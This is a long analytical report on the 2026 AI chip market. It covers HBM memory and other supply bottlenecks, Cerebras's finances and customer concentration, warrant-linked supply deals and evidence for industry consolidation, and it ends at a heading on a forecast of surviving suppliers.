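SK hynix's M15X plant in South Korea shows how slowly supply responds, even when the building is nearly finished. In October 2025, TrendForce cited a report that the company had begun installing equipment there, with an investment of more than 20 trillion won (about $15 billion). SK hynix expects the plant to reach full capacity at the end of 2026, about 14 months later. A maker that has to construct a building first would take longer.

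TrendForce's analyst told the Goldman Sachs webinar that the main obstacles to expanding memory production are a lack of cleanroom space (the dust-free halls where chips are made) and long waits for equipment. Samsung and SK hynix can each add 80,000 to 100,000 wafers a month in 2027, but most of Samsung's increase will go to HBM. The analyst doesn't expect new plants to make a real difference until 2028.

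Memory makers can also choose to expand slowly. SK hynix is constructing its new buildings ahead of schedule, but will open the cleanrooms in stages and install equipment according to demand. This protects it from a glut, and it means the length of the shortage depends partly on the makers' decisions. A shortage that lasts until 2030 is therefore less certain than one that lasts through 2027, because few new plants can open by then whatever the makers decide.

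### Packaging, wafers, power and sites

Advanced packaging joins the processor to its HBM. The leading method is TSMC's CoWoS. TrendForce expects capacity for this kind of packaging to grow 83% by the end of 2027, from 150,000 to 275,000 wafers a month. It expects Samsung's and SK hynix's combined capacity for wiring DRAM dies into stacks to grow 42%, from 380,000 to 540,000. Sean concludes that memory will be the tighter limit in 2027.

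Growth rates alone don't establish that conclusion. If packaging starts out much scarcer than memory, it could grow faster and still be the tighter limit. The shift to 8-layer stacks also lets the same stacking capacity supply more GPUs. If all stacks had 12 layers at the start, moving about 58% of the dies to 8-layer stacks would let the number of stacks grow as fast as packaging. TrendForce's forecast for the second half of 2027 is close to that share, so packaging could be about as tight as memory by the end of that year.

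Leading-edge wafers, which TSMC uses to make the processors themselves, are also scarce. *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도* (권, 2026) quotes an analyst at Eugene Investment & Securities who says TSMC can't handle all its orders and that some are going to Intel and Samsung. Samsung expects demand for its own advanced production lines to exceed capacity in 2027. This shortage can limit memory too, because SK hynix uses a TSMC process for the base dies of its HBM4.

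Power and sites are harder to compare with memory. SK hynix says the electricity capacity cloud companies have secured will more than double in 2027, faster than the 54% growth TrendForce forecasts for AI chips. But a site with a power contract may not be ready, and SK hynix has a reason to play down limits that would reduce its sales. Investors seem less confident. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that SK hynix's shares were just over 50% below their mid-year peak, partly because of bottlenecks in data center construction and doubts about returns on AI spending.

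The GPUs built with the forecast HBM would need roughly 59 gigawatts of power, or nearly 600 sites of 100 megawatts. Sales of $200 billion at $3.70 per gigabit would be about 6.8 billion gigabytes, enough for 23 million GPUs with as much memory as Rubin, and Nvidia puts the power for a whole site at 2.5 kilowatts per GPU. Chips with more memory per watt would need less, and some of the HBM will be in stock or in transit at the end of the year. But if the industry connects far less than 59 gigawatts in 2027, finished racks will have to wait for electricity.

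Rani Borkar, who runs Microsoft's data center hardware group, has a different view, Peddie reports. She calls memory "a system problem" and argues that operators lose output to idle memory, stalled processors and poor scheduling, as well as to shortages. Using existing machines better would help no matter which part is scarce, but it would not show that memory is plentiful. Microsoft, as a large buyer, also has an interest in lower prices.

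| Possible limit | Who points to it | What would show that it is the tightest |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | TrendForce, SK hynix, Samsung | Processors or packaging lines wait for HBM, and chip companies keep cutting memory per chip |
| Advanced packaging | Few of these analysts for 2027, though the shift to 8-layer stacks could make it the limit | HBM stocks build up and its price falls while packaging lines stay full |
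| Leading-edge wafers | Eugene Investment & Securities | Packaging lines and HBM stand idle, and more processor orders move to Intel or Samsung |
| Power and sites | Investors worried about construction delays | Cloud companies postpone deliveries or store finished racks |
| Poor use of existing machines | Microsoft's Borkar | Operators raise output sharply without new hardware and then cut their orders |

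Memory is the chip component most likely to be holding the industry back in late 2026 and most of 2027. Nvidia is committing money years ahead to secure it, and chip companies are accepting less of it per chip. It is less clear that memory is a tighter limit than power, because a cloud company may order memory years before it knows whether its sites will be ready. Postponed deliveries would be the most useful sign that power is the tighter limit, especially if HBM prices fell at the same time.

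## How to judge whether an AI chip company has a business

A chip company that has secured memory, packaging and electricity still needs customers who keep paying. In its October release, Jon Peddie Research (JPR) said the market is starting to sort out "who actually has a business". It said investors now look more closely at six things: revenue, power use, memory, software, manufacturing capacity and a believable path to profit. JPR names no investors and sets no thresholds for these criteria, so the table gives a way to check each one.

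| Criterion | What to check | Where to find it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Sales under standard accounting rules, the share from the largest customers, and how soon orders turn into sales | Quarterly reports, in the notes on revenue and customers | The company quotes only adjusted revenue or the total value of a contract |
| Power use | Output per watt at the speed customers want, and sites with enough electricity for the capacity promised | Benchmarks with power measurements; notes on leases | The power figure covers the chip alone |
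| Memory | Capacity and bandwidth for the intended models, and a supply contract for any HBM | Data sheets; purchase commitments | A launch date but no memory supplier |
| Software | Customers running their own models without the vendor's engineers | Public documentation and code; announcements by customers | Every example comes from the vendor |
| Manufacturing | Reserved wafers, packaging and assembly | Purchase commitments and risk factors | Large orders but no reserved capacity |
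| Route to profit | Gross margin, operating expenses and cash | Income and cash flow statements | Losses that grow as fast as sales |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product or running the service. It gives a quick test of the last criterion:

*Break-even revenue = operating expenses ÷ gross margin.*

A private company publishes none of these accounts, but a large buyer can ask to see them in confidence before signing.

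### Cerebras: revenue and customers

Cerebras, a Californian company whose chip takes up a whole silicon wafer, raised $6.2 billion after costs when it went public on Nasdaq in May 2026. The table combines first-quarter figures from Cerebras' *Form 10-Q* (2026), second-quarter figures from Barchart and third-quarter revenue from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth from a year earlier | Net loss |
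|---|---|---|---|
| First | $193.4 million | 94% | $14.0 million |
| Second | $180 million | 75% | $450.5 million |
| Third | $210.8 million | 55% | about $150 million |

The last figure is the reported loss of 67 cents a share multiplied by the roughly 227 million shares outstanding in June. The second-quarter loss was probably so large because many staff share awards vested when the company went public.

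Cerebras also reports "core revenue", which was $230.9 million in the third quarter, up 70%. To calculate it, Cerebras starts with ordinary revenue, subtracts customers' reimbursements for costs such as rent and electricity (pass-through revenue), and adds back the cost of warrants it has given to customers. A warrant is a right to buy a company's shares at a fixed price. Accounting rules treat a warrant given to a customer as a discount, so the company deducts its value from revenue as the customer buys the company's products.

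The warrants cost $36.4 million in the third quarter, so the pass-through revenue must have been about $16 million. Revenue would have been $247 million before the deduction for warrants, so Cerebras gave customers back about 15% of what it billed, in shares. Core revenue is useful for measuring how much computing Cerebras sells, but an investor who relies on it alone misses that discount, which has grown from $2.1 million in the first quarter.

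Two customers accounted for 74% of Cerebras's first-quarter revenue (63% and 11%), down from 88% a year earlier. They are related parties, so they count as almost a single customer. Cerebras doesn't identify them in the filing, but it lists the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 and an Abu Dhabi university, MBZUAI, among its main customers. It also billed 64% of its sales in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, which suggests that G42 and MBZUAI are the two customers.

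OpenAI will soon matter more than either. It brought Cerebras only $16.9 million in the first quarter, but it accounts for a significant part of the company's backlog of contracted but undelivered work. OpenAI has committed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity over three or four years and has an option on another 1,250 megawatts by the end of 2030. An analyst should count only the 750 megawatts as sold.

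Cerebras expected the backlog of $25.0 billion at the end of March to become revenue slowly:

| Period | Share of backlog | Revenue | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| To March 2028 | 16% | $4.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| April 2028 to March 2030 | 45% | $11.3 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Later | 39% | $9.8 billion | not given |

Cerebras forecasts core revenue of $940 million to $960 million for 2026. To meet this schedule, it would have to roughly double its annual sales in the first two years and reach about six times their 2026 level in the next two. Part of the backlog is pass-through revenue for OpenAI's first 250 megawatts, so not all of it is payment for computing.

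Cerebras' backlog had reached $26 billion by the end of September. Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, reports that Cerebras had recently signed Amazon Web Services and Oracle and announced Microsoft as a customer in November. He worries that these contracts are small because the backlog grew only slightly. That may be true of Amazon and Oracle. But Cerebras' chief executive, Andrew Feldman, said the Microsoft agreement was about a month old on 12 November, so Cerebras signed it after the quarter ended, and the September backlog can't show how large it is.

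### Cerebras: power, memory, software and manufacturing

OpenAI's contract specifies capacity in megawatts, so Cerebras has to find buildings with enough electricity as well as make chips. In the first quarter, it signed data center leases that will cost about $2.3 billion over their terms, but these weren't enough to meet short-term demand. Quartz (2026) reports that Cerebras is temporarily leasing back capacity it had installed for an existing client, which will cut its gross margin on cloud services by 10 to 15 percentage points for the rest of 2026. The leases are evidence that Cerebras is securing sites, but a buyer would need a benchmark with power measurements to judge how much computing its machines do per megawatt.

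Cerebras is less exposed to the memory shortage than most of its competitors because its chip relies on SRAM rather than HBM. Feldman told analysts that long waits for GPUs and their rising cost create an opening for Cerebras. SRAM's drawback is its limited capacity. One way around this is to combine AMD's rack systems with Cerebras chips, which AMD plans to do, according to 财联社's *英伟达高管称Groq机架已全面量产 AI推理“低延迟”大战升温* (2026).

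The best evidence on Cerebras's software is that OpenAI, a demanding customer, uses its chips for a commercial service, an "Ultrafast" mode for which OpenAI promises 750 tokens per second. Cerebras also depends less than before on customers learning to program its hardware. Cloud and other services made up two-thirds of third-quarter revenue, and cloud customers can send requests to a model without programming the chip. Revenue from hardware, which customers have to run themselves, fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million in a year. Part of that fall was due to warrants, and core hardware revenue was $86 million, an underlying decline of about 11%.

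Manufacturing is the weakest of the six. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO* reports that the company buys all its components and manufacturing services by purchase order, with no commitments on capacity or volume. No contract guarantees Cerebras its supply if a factory gives priority to a larger customer. Its first-quarter filing lists only $12.1 million of non-cancelable long-term purchase obligations, which are for consulting and other services. Nvidia had $390 billion of supply commitments in October. Buying by purchase order does protect Cerebras from paying for parts it can't use, which would matter if OpenAI delayed its sites. But the company has now committed billions of dollars to buildings without a similar guarantee that it will have chips to put in them.

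### Cerebras: the route to profit

Cerebras made a profit of $237.8 million in 2025, but only because of a $363 million accounting gain on a contract to sell shares. Without the gain, it would have lost roughly $125 million before any change in tax.

In the third quarter of 2026, the gross margin was 20%, far below the 35.7% that analysts expected, and operating expenses were $266.2 million, according to 第一财经's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026). Those figures give an operating loss of about $224 million. Cerebras' own adjusted measure shows an operating loss of 14% of core revenue, or $32 million. Stock compensation of $155.1 million and the $36.4 million of warrants explain almost the entire difference. (Wheatley describes the loss of 67 cents a share as excluding stock compensation. It must include it, since an operating loss of $32 million is only about 14 cents a share.)

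Stock compensation and warrants don't use cash, so the adjusted loss is a better guide to how long the company's cash will last. But each new share reduces existing shareholders' portion of the company, and the full loss better reflects what they give up. Some of the stock compensation will continue for years. Cerebras, for example, will spread the $531 million cost of one set of awards to its two top executives over about three to six years.

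Cerebras has a long-term gross margin target of at least 60%. At that margin, it would need revenue of about $444 million a quarter to cover its third-quarter operating expenses, just over twice its actual revenue. At its actual margin of 20%, it would need $1.3 billion. The company expects core revenue of $310 million to $330 million in the fourth quarter, so becoming profitable depends as much on raising the margin as on increasing revenue. The best sign of progress would be a higher margin once the leaseback ends. In August, Cerebras (2026) forecast a core gross margin of 41 to 43% for the year.

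Cerebras has time to build its business. Including the proceeds of its IPO, it had roughly $8 billion available, plus about $1 billion that it may spend only on OpenAI's project. Its operations generated $12 million in cash in the first quarter, helped by about $51 million in advance payments and deposits from customers. Even so, Feldman said in November that the company was evaluating its financing options.

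By these checks, Cerebras has real revenue, a product that a leading AI company relies on, and enough cash to keep operating. It doesn't yet have a broad customer base or secure manufacturing, and its sales don't cover its costs. A buyer can reasonably expect it to survive the next two years, but an investor's return depends mainly on OpenAI's contract.

### Enflame and Syntiant

JPR's release also briefly mentions Enflame, whose flotation completed a wave of Chinese flotations, and Syntiant, which filed to list on Nasdaq. The release gives no revenue, loss or customer figures for either company. A flotation is not evidence of a viable business, since Cerebras floated while making a loss, and a company that has only filed can still withdraw. The figures worth checking in the two prospectuses differ somewhat because the companies face different risks.

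The first things to check about Enflame are what share of its sales comes from its largest customer and whether that customer also owns shares in the company. The risk factors should explain which factories and memory makers can still supply it under export controls. Cash also matters, because raising more has become harder in China. Harold (2026), in *AI could make RISC-V. Could it also break it?*, cites a Reuters report that an index of Chinese technology shares had fallen about 40% from its July peak by late October. Shares in the GPU companies MetaX and Moore Threads had roughly halved. As Harold points out, falling share prices don't mean falling sales, but a chip company with customers can still need new investment to reach production.

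Syntiant should be easier to check because a company listing on Nasdaq has to publish audited accounts and disclose any customer that provides 10% or more of revenue. For a maker of chips for small devices, it is important to know how much revenue comes from AI processors and how much from other products. A chip company also earns little from a device maker's decision to use its chip until the device sells, so the prospectus should show shipments as well as agreements. Without these figures, readers can only guess whether Enflame or Syntiant has a business.

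### The Amazon and Qualcomm agreement

JPR lists Amazon's agreement with Qualcomm, the phone chip company, as a sign that the industry has entered a capital-markets phase. Like Cerebras, Qualcomm gave a large customer a warrant. The agreement works as follows:

1. On 8 September 2026, the companies agreed to develop custom chips and optical connections for Amazon's AI data centers. Qualcomm (2026) describes the collaboration as covering several generations of products, and the first phase is for inference.
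2. Qualcomm gave Amazon a warrant to buy up to 25 million of its shares at $161.26 each. The right lasts until September 2036. Buying them all would cost Amazon about $4 billion.
3. Amazon can use the warrant only for shares that have vested, meaning that it has met the conditions attached to them. The first 3.75 million, or 15%, vested immediately in return for initial purchase commitments.
4. The other 21.25 million vest in stages. Sidley (2026), Qualcomm's law firm, lists the conditions as certain commercial arrangements, purchase orders and actual purchases. The last shares vest only when Amazon's payments reach $60 billion.
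5. Amazon then chooses whether to buy. If Qualcomm's shares trade above $161.26, it gains the difference. If they never do, the warrant is worthless when it expires.

The warrant's share price, expiry date and first 3.75 million shares are firm, as are the initial purchase commitments, though their size is unclear. The rest of the $60 billion is optional. Peddie (2026), in *Amazon bets $60 billion on Qualcomm*, explains that the figure is the maximum in the vesting schedule and carries no purchase commitment or guaranteed backlog. His headline suggests a firm commitment, as does Reuters' *Qualcomm, Amazon to develop custom chips for AI data centers* (2026), which describes the share rights as coming "in exchange for $60 billion in business". The purchases can also include complete systems, technology and manufacturing services, so the full $60 billion would not all be sales of AI processors.

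#### Do warrants make demand look stronger than it is?

Critics of such deals say the seller is paying the buyer to buy. An order might then reflect the value of the shares as much as the quality of the chip. Investors might still read it as proof of demand and push up the share price, which would make the warrant more valuable. Qualcomm also plans to use more of Amazon's cloud services to design its chips, so money flows both ways. According to Harold, the Bank of England warned in September that complex AI financing, including circular investment relationships, could amplify losses. The warning applies to a downturn and doesn't show that any particular order is artificial.

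Peddie defends the agreement, arguing that it gives both companies a reason to increase volume and gives Qualcomm a large customer whose name will help it win others. The size of the incentive supports his argument. If Qualcomm's share price doubled from $161.26, the full warrant would be worth about $4 billion to Amazon, or 6.7% of the $60 billion it would have spent. If the price rose by half, the gain would be 3.4%. A discount of that size could decide a close contest between two suppliers, but Amazon would hardly spend $60 billion on chips it didn't need just to get the discount. Peddie also reports that Meta signed up for a Qualcomm server processor in June, and mentions no warrant in that deal.

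The objection is more serious for Cerebras. OpenAI holds a warrant for up to 33.4 million Cerebras shares at $0.00001 each. At the flotation price of $185, all of those shares would be worth $6.2 billion. Cerebras deducts the value of the shares from its revenue, but it uses their estimated value when it issued the warrant, $82.02 each, so the deductions understate the discount at the flotation price. OpenAI also lent Cerebras about $1 billion to build the capacity OpenAI is buying, and Cerebras can repay the loan in computing services. If OpenAI ended the contract for most reasons other than its own serious breach, the loan could fall due at once.

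There are also reasonable arguments for this arrangement. A young company can't easily borrow billions of dollars to build data centers, and a loan from the customer works much like payment in advance. Most of the shares vest only as Cerebras delivers capacity or reaches other milestones. But one customer that receives shares, lends the money and provides much of the backlog is weaker evidence of wider demand than three separate customers paying cash.

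Marvell, another chip designer, gave Google a similar warrant in August, for about 59 million shares worth up to $12.2 billion. An analyst can compare all three deals by counting only binding orders as demand, subtracting the warrant's value from the price, and leaving the ceiling out of forecasts.

### Too many chips and too few customers?

On 22 September 2026, JPR published a free white paper on what it sees as an oversupply of AI chip companies. Peddie writes in his summary that the number of suppliers grew 267% from 2012, but the number of customers did not keep pace. He adds that most founders admitted they would not catch Nvidia and turned to chips for devices.

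Some press coverage dates the 267% growth to 2012–2018 instead. The difference is large. IEEE Computer Society reports, from JPR's data, that the founding of start-ups peaked in 2018 and that 54% of them had appeared by then. If the number of suppliers followed the same pattern, it has grown about 1.85-fold since 2018. The two readings then give:

| Period of the 267% growth | Growth from 2012 to 2018 | Growth from 2012 to 2026 | Suppliers in 2012, if there are 154 now |
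|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2026 | 98% | 267% | 42 |
| 2012 to 2018 | 267% | about 580% | 23 |

This check is rough because it ignores closures and treats established companies like start-ups. Both starting numbers are possible, and both fit Jon Peddie Research (2026), which puts the peak in new entrants between 2017 and 2021. The longer period is the better reading because Peddie's own wording is the more direct evidence, and because JPR would have had little reason to put the smaller number in its headline if the total had grown by 580%.

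The claim about customers is harder to test because Peddie's summary doesn't include a count of them, and the number of customers may not be the right measure. Nvidia's sales show that demand for AI chips is enormous, but GPU makers take most of the money. If JPR's $588 billion is an annual figure, Peddie's estimates leave roughly $35 billion a year for other suppliers. Divided equally among 100 companies, that would be $350 million each, which is less than Cerebras' operating expenses of about $440 million a year, even without stock compensation.

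Few of those companies would need to spend as much as Cerebras, and a small firm selling chips for hearing aids or factory sensors could operate on far less. Even so, the sum supports JPR's main argument that there isn't enough business outside GPUs for a hundred companies that all want to supply large data centers.

### Start-ups that won large contracts

Cerebras is the clearest evidence that customers will buy from a start-up. OpenAI, Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft are among the largest buyers of computing. One 750-megawatt contract can be worth more to a small supplier than a long list of customers.

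Groq also licensed its technology to Nvidia in a deal worth $20 billion, and its founder, Jonathan Ross, became Nvidia's chief software architect. 财联社 reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, planned to give Groq chips about a quarter of the data center space he intends for coding applications. The deal and Huang's plan are strong evidence that the chip is useful, but weaker evidence that Groq had a business of its own, since Nvidia's sales force and factory contacts now bring the product to market.

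Both companies succeeded by producing faster answers for users who will pay for speed, rather than by replacing GPUs. Other start-ups can find customers the same way, and SambaNova's deal with JPMorganChase is a smaller example. But the market can support only a limited number of suppliers of the same service, and Nvidia is now one of them.

Cerebras expects its first revenue from Microsoft in the first quarter of 2027. If Microsoft pays for a large amount of capacity without a loan or a warrant, that will be better evidence of demand for start-ups' chips than the OpenAI contract is.

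## How to tell whether consolidation has begun

An industry consolidates when the number of independent firms falls or when its largest firms take a bigger share of sales. Either can happen without the other. Fifty small suppliers of AI processors could close without changing Nvidia's share by a percentage point, and Nvidia could gain share while start-ups kept appearing.

Of the developments that Jon Peddie Research grouped under consolidation, only Microchip's purchase of Hailo and Analog Devices' agreement to buy Alif reduce the number of independent suppliers. The share listings and the funding rounds at Euclyd, Efficient Computer and Oxmiq Labs tend to keep companies independent. Amazon's agreement with Qualcomm also removes no supplier, and it could reduce Nvidia's market share if it helps Qualcomm win data center business.

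The grouping makes more sense to an investor. *AI processor start-ups* calls flotation and acquisition the two "exit paths", because either one lets early investors sell their shares. Peddie puts the average time from founding to flotation at 5.7 years and from founding to acquisition at seven. He says the acquired companies were founded after 2020, which can't be right if they took seven years on average to sell. A chip buyer loses an independent supplier only through an acquisition. Flotations can still lead to takeovers, since a listed company can pay with its own shares. Electronic Design counted 37 public companies "in acquisition mode" in January 2026.

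### The deals of 2025 and 2026

Peddie (2026) writes in *Microchip acquires edge AI leader Hailo* that NXP bought Kinara roughly 18 months before September 2026. The contents page of Jon Peddie Research's fourth-quarter 2025 edition lists the Rivos and Esperanto deals. The table includes these deals along with the larger transactions.

| Buyer and target | What the target makes | Date | Price | Status |
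|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXP and Kinara | Edge AI chips | Early 2025 | Not confirmed | Completed |
| Meta and Rivos | RISC-V processors | Late 2025 | Not confirmed | Reported as an acquisition |
| Ainekko and Esperanto | RISC-V processors | Late 2025 | Not confirmed | Purchase of designs only |
| Nvidia and Groq | Data center inference chips | December 2025 | $20 billion | Licence signed and staff hired |
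| AMD and Taalas | Inference chips | August 2026 | Not confirmed | Announced |
| Microchip and Hailo | Edge AI chips | Signed 24 July 2026 | Undisclosed | Completed 21 September |
| Analog Devices and Alif | Edge microcontrollers | Signed September 2026 | $1.35 billion, plus up to $200 million | Completed by 13 November |

Microchip bought Hailo in a distressed sale. The Israeli company had raised about $344 million and reached a valuation of $1 billion in 2021. CTech's *Microchip acquires Hailo after Israeli AI chip startup's dramatic fall* reports that Hailo later took emergency loans and cut staff, and that its planned merger with a listed shell company collapsed as Hailo's valuation fell below $500 million. Microchip (2026) did not disclose the price and said the deal would have no material effect on its results. Globes' *Microchip buys Israeli edge AI chipmaker Hailo* describes the price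 as a small amount and reports that industry sources expect most of Hailo's 110 employees to move to Microchip.

Alif looks much healthier. Analog Devices (2026) said that Alif's chips were already shipping in production, and agreed to pay $1.35 billion in cash, plus up to $200 million more if certain conditions are met. The deal closed after JPR's release (Evertiq, *Analog Devices completes acquisition of Alif Semiconductor*, 2026).

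A takeover doesn't have to reduce a customer's choice of products. Microchip is known for keeping products available for decades, and Peddie expects it to continue Hailo's chips as a separate line. A factory that needs spare parts for 15 years may be safer with Microchip than it was with a start-up that relied on emergency loans.

Both of JPR's examples, Hailo and Alif, make edge chips, which run AI inside devices such as cameras, robots and sensors. JPR's claims about racks and memory are mainly about data centers. Hailo and Alif don't compete with Nvidia's racks, so their sales are weak evidence of consolidation among the suppliers a data center buyer would consider.

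JPR's release doesn't mention AMD's deal for Taalas, a Canadian start-up, which also fell in the third quarter and would have been a more relevant example. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) gives the deal's purpose in its title. A chip with a model's weights built into its circuits doesn't have to fetch them from memory at every decode step, but it can't switch to a different model. The deal is therefore relevant to JPR's claim about memory as well as its claim about consolidation. Headlines differ on the deal's status. Hsiao's *AMD to buy Taalas in push for faster AI inference chips* (2026) describes a future purchase, so it is safer to count the deal as announced than as completed.

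Not every deal is evidence of consolidation among processor suppliers. TechInsights (2026) discussed Qualcomm's Alphawave deal together with Nvidia's Groq deal, but Alphawave designs high-speed connections, so buying it doesn't remove a processor supplier. Ainekko's purchase of Esperanto's designs may have replaced one small company with another. JPR's contents page has a heading about whether Intel is making another acquisition, but that is only a rumor until the companies sign an agreement.

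### Nvidia's $20 billion deal with Groq

Nvidia's agreement with Groq is a licence-and-hire deal, in which a company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key staff without buying the start-up. Peddie reports that the licence is nonexclusive, so Groq can license the same technology to others.

Many sources call Nvidia's deal with Groq an acquisition anyway. TechInsights does so without qualification. *December AI Deals Intensify Competition in Compute, Infrastructure, and Agentic Automation*, from the antitrust law firm Mogin Law, says Nvidia acquired "major Groq assets". JPR has described the deal in several ways, including as an "acquisition-licensing deal", an "acquisition" and a payment "for the assets".

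There are good reasons to count Nvidia's deal with Groq as consolidation. Nvidia now has Groq's technology, its founder and a product on sale, which is most of what a takeover would have given it. It also paid about ten times the nearly $2 billion that Groq had raised, far more than a company would normally pay just to license some designs.

The legal difference can still affect how regulators treat the deal. Analog Devices had to wait for a US merger review period to expire before it could buy Alif. A nonexclusive licence generally doesn't require a merger filing, though competition authorities can investigate one. Nothing public shows that Nvidia chose a licence for this reason.

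TechInsights goes too far in arguing that the deal "locked down" decode acceleration and left every other vendor "without access to the solution". Groq can still license its designs, and Nvidia's rivals have found alternatives. AMD plans to combine its racks with Cerebras chips and has agreed to buy Taalas, while Intel has paired its GPUs with SambaNova's chips. Nvidia's hiring of Groq's engineers probably hindered rivals more than the licence did, because few other people know how to develop the design further.

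A count of independent suppliers should include a start-up only if it still designs new chips and competes for customers. By that standard, it is reasonable to count Groq as lost while noting that the transaction was not a takeover. JPR also seems to exclude Groq. Its December comparison has 159 active companies besides AMD, Intel and Nvidia, and those three bring the number to 162, the tracker's full total. A list of takeovers alone would miss the Groq deal, which cost almost 15 times as much as Alif.

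### Are acquisitions becoming more frequent?

JPR's baseline comes from its 2025 annual study. Peddie's *Mapping the $387B AI processor landscape* reports about three acquisitions a year since 2022, while an Electronic Design article he co-wrote gives seven. Three is more plausible, because seven a year would make 28 acquisitions from 2022 to 2025, and the Electronic Design article counts only 21 acquisitions and failures in total by the end of 2025. Seven a year would fit that total only if all 21 happened within three years, but Intel bought the AI chip companies Movidius and Habana Labs well before 2022.

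By 24 September 2026, Peddie had counted a total of 25 acquisitions and two closures. The number for 2026 depends on whether the earlier total of 21 included failures as well as acquisitions, because JPR has described it both ways. The table gives the result for each reading. The last column assumes that acquisitions occur independently at a steady average of three a year, or 2.2 by 24 September.

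| What the earlier 21 covered | Acquisitions in 2026 to 24 September | Annual rate | Chance of at least that many at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisitions only | 4 | 5.5 | 18% |
| Acquisitions and both closures | 6 | 8.2 | 2% |

Four acquisitions would be within normal variation, but six would be fairly good evidence of a faster pace. The second percentage is probably too low, because one large sale can prompt others. After the Groq deal, a venture investor told Fortune (2026) that consolidation looked increasingly likely, though he found it hard to tell which start-ups had something significant.

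The third quarter looks busier, with the Hailo, Taalas and Alif deals all announced within about seven weeks, but that could be chance. At three deals a year, any given quarter has a 4% chance of three or more, so about 0.8 such quarters would be expected among the 19 since the start of 2022. A full year is a better test. At the old rate, the chance of eight or more acquisitions in 2027 would be about 1%.

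### Are more suppliers leaving than arriving?

JPR's supplier count rose during 2026, whereas consolidation should reduce it. Peddie's running totals show how many companies JPR has added and removed. The first row comes from his undated article on start-ups, whose figures match others JPR gave in January.

| Date | Companies that have entered | Acquired or closed | Still active |
|---|---|---|---|
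| About January 2026 | 163 | 21 | 142 |
| 24 September 2026 | 181 | 27 | 154 |
| 4 December 2026 | 191 | 29 | 162 |

By these figures, 28 companies entered and about eight left. The middle row gives 154 suppliers, the same number as the October report, so JPR evidently built that report's count from the same list.

Many of the 28 additions to JPR's list may not be new companies. The 2025 annual study left out makers of computer-vision chips but named 14 of them and said a future edition might include them in an appendix. One of them, BrainChip, appears in the October 2026 release. If JPR added all 14 during 2026, they would make up half of the 28. Departures would match or exceed the number of new companies only if at least 20 of the 28 already existed.

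The number of departures is uncertain too. Two closures among 181 companies in 16 years is very few for an industry of start-ups, and some firms have probably stopped work without announcing it. According to GraphicSpeak's *Now there's more to JPR's AI processors research*, JPR now keeps a log of company announcements and regards firms with no public activity as clear candidates for a sale or closure. When JPR starts removing such firms, its count could drop sharply even if they stopped work years earlier. Its totals also contain errors or changes of definition, since a cumulative total cannot fall but the number of flotations fell from 17 to 14 between January and September.

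Founding dates avoid most of these problems, because a company's founding year doesn't change when JPR discovers it. JPR's articles disagree on what share of start-ups had appeared by the peak year of 2018: IEEE Computer Society gives 54% and Electronic Design gives 75%. JPR counted 120 start-ups in January 2026, so the two percentages imply:

| Share founded by the end of 2018 | Founded 2019–2025 | Average per year |
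|---|---|---|
| 54% | 55 | 7.9 |
| 75% | 30 | 4.3 |

Six to eight companies left in 2026 up to 4 December, depending on whether the 21 included the two closures. That is an annual rate of 6.5 to 8.6, so departures roughly match or already exceed new foundings. The current founding rate is probably below the founding averages used here, since JPR says the surge of new entrants ended in 2021. The number of start-ups has probably stopped growing, which supports JPR's claim better than its supplier count does.

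Besides start-ups, large companies such as Xiaomi and DeepSeek can begin designing chips, and each one that does adds a supplier without founding a new firm.

### Are the largest suppliers taking a bigger share?

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of all suppliers' market shares:

*Index = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …,*

where each *s* is one supplier's share in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000, and 100 equal suppliers score 100. The US merger guidelines of 2023 treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

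The best available figures are Gartner's for 2025. Dividing Nvidia's $125.7 billion by the total of over $200 billion gives Nvidia a share of at most 63%. The true share is somewhat lower because Nvidia also sells chips for games. No source gives reliable shares for the other firms, but the index can be calculated for the extreme cases.

| How the other 37% is divided | Nvidia's part of the index | Everyone else's part | Total |
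|---|---|---|---|
| Equally among 153 suppliers | 3,969 | 9 | 3,978 |
| 31% to one other GPU maker, the rest scattered | 3,969 | about 961 | about 4,930 |
| All to one rival | 3,969 | 1,369 | 5,338 |

The middle row uses Peddie's estimate that GPU makers have 94% of the market. In every row the index is more than twice the threshold of 1,800, and it would stay above that threshold unless Nvidia's share were below about 42%. The market was therefore highly concentrated before JPR announced that consolidation had started.

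If consolidation is beginning, the index should be rising, but the evidence for that is weak. Nvidia's revenue in the October 2026 quarter was double that of a year earlier. AMD's data center revenue, which includes ordinary server processors, rose 97% in its latest quarter. If the two companies grow at almost the same rate, neither gains much on the other. Cerebras grew 55%, so it probably lost share. Google uses many of its TPUs itself, and no public figure shows how fast their value is growing.

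The takeovers hardly affect the index. When two suppliers merge, it rises by twice the product of their shares. If Groq had 0.1% of the market, or about $200 million in sales, moving that share to Nvidia would add 13 points. If Microchip and Hailo each had 0.1%, their merger would add 0.02. The threshold in the US guidelines is a rise of more than 100 points, and Nvidia would have to take over a supplier with about 0.8% of the market to cause one. Counting acquisitions measures how many choices are disappearing, but the leader's growth affects concentration far more.

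A worldwide index can also miss consolidation in one part of the market. After the sales of Kinara and Hailo, Peddie counts three independent edge companies left, with four established chip makers as possible buyers. Going from five to three in about 18 months would be real consolidation. But his group must be narrow, because he also says many of the 102 private firms on JPR's earlier list were aiming at small devices and the edge. He may be counting only companies with mature products and many customers.

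China's market for enterprise AI chips may be even more concentrated than the world market. *Denglin advances Hong Kong IPO plans* (Blackwood, 2026) cites figures from the research firm Frost & Sullivan that rank Denglin third in this segment with about 1% of sales, so no lower-ranked supplier can have more than that. Even if 20 others had 1% each, the top two would together hold 79%, and the index would be at least 3,120. These figures suggest a concentrated market, although Blackwood calls it fragmented.

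### JPR's forecast of 25 survivors

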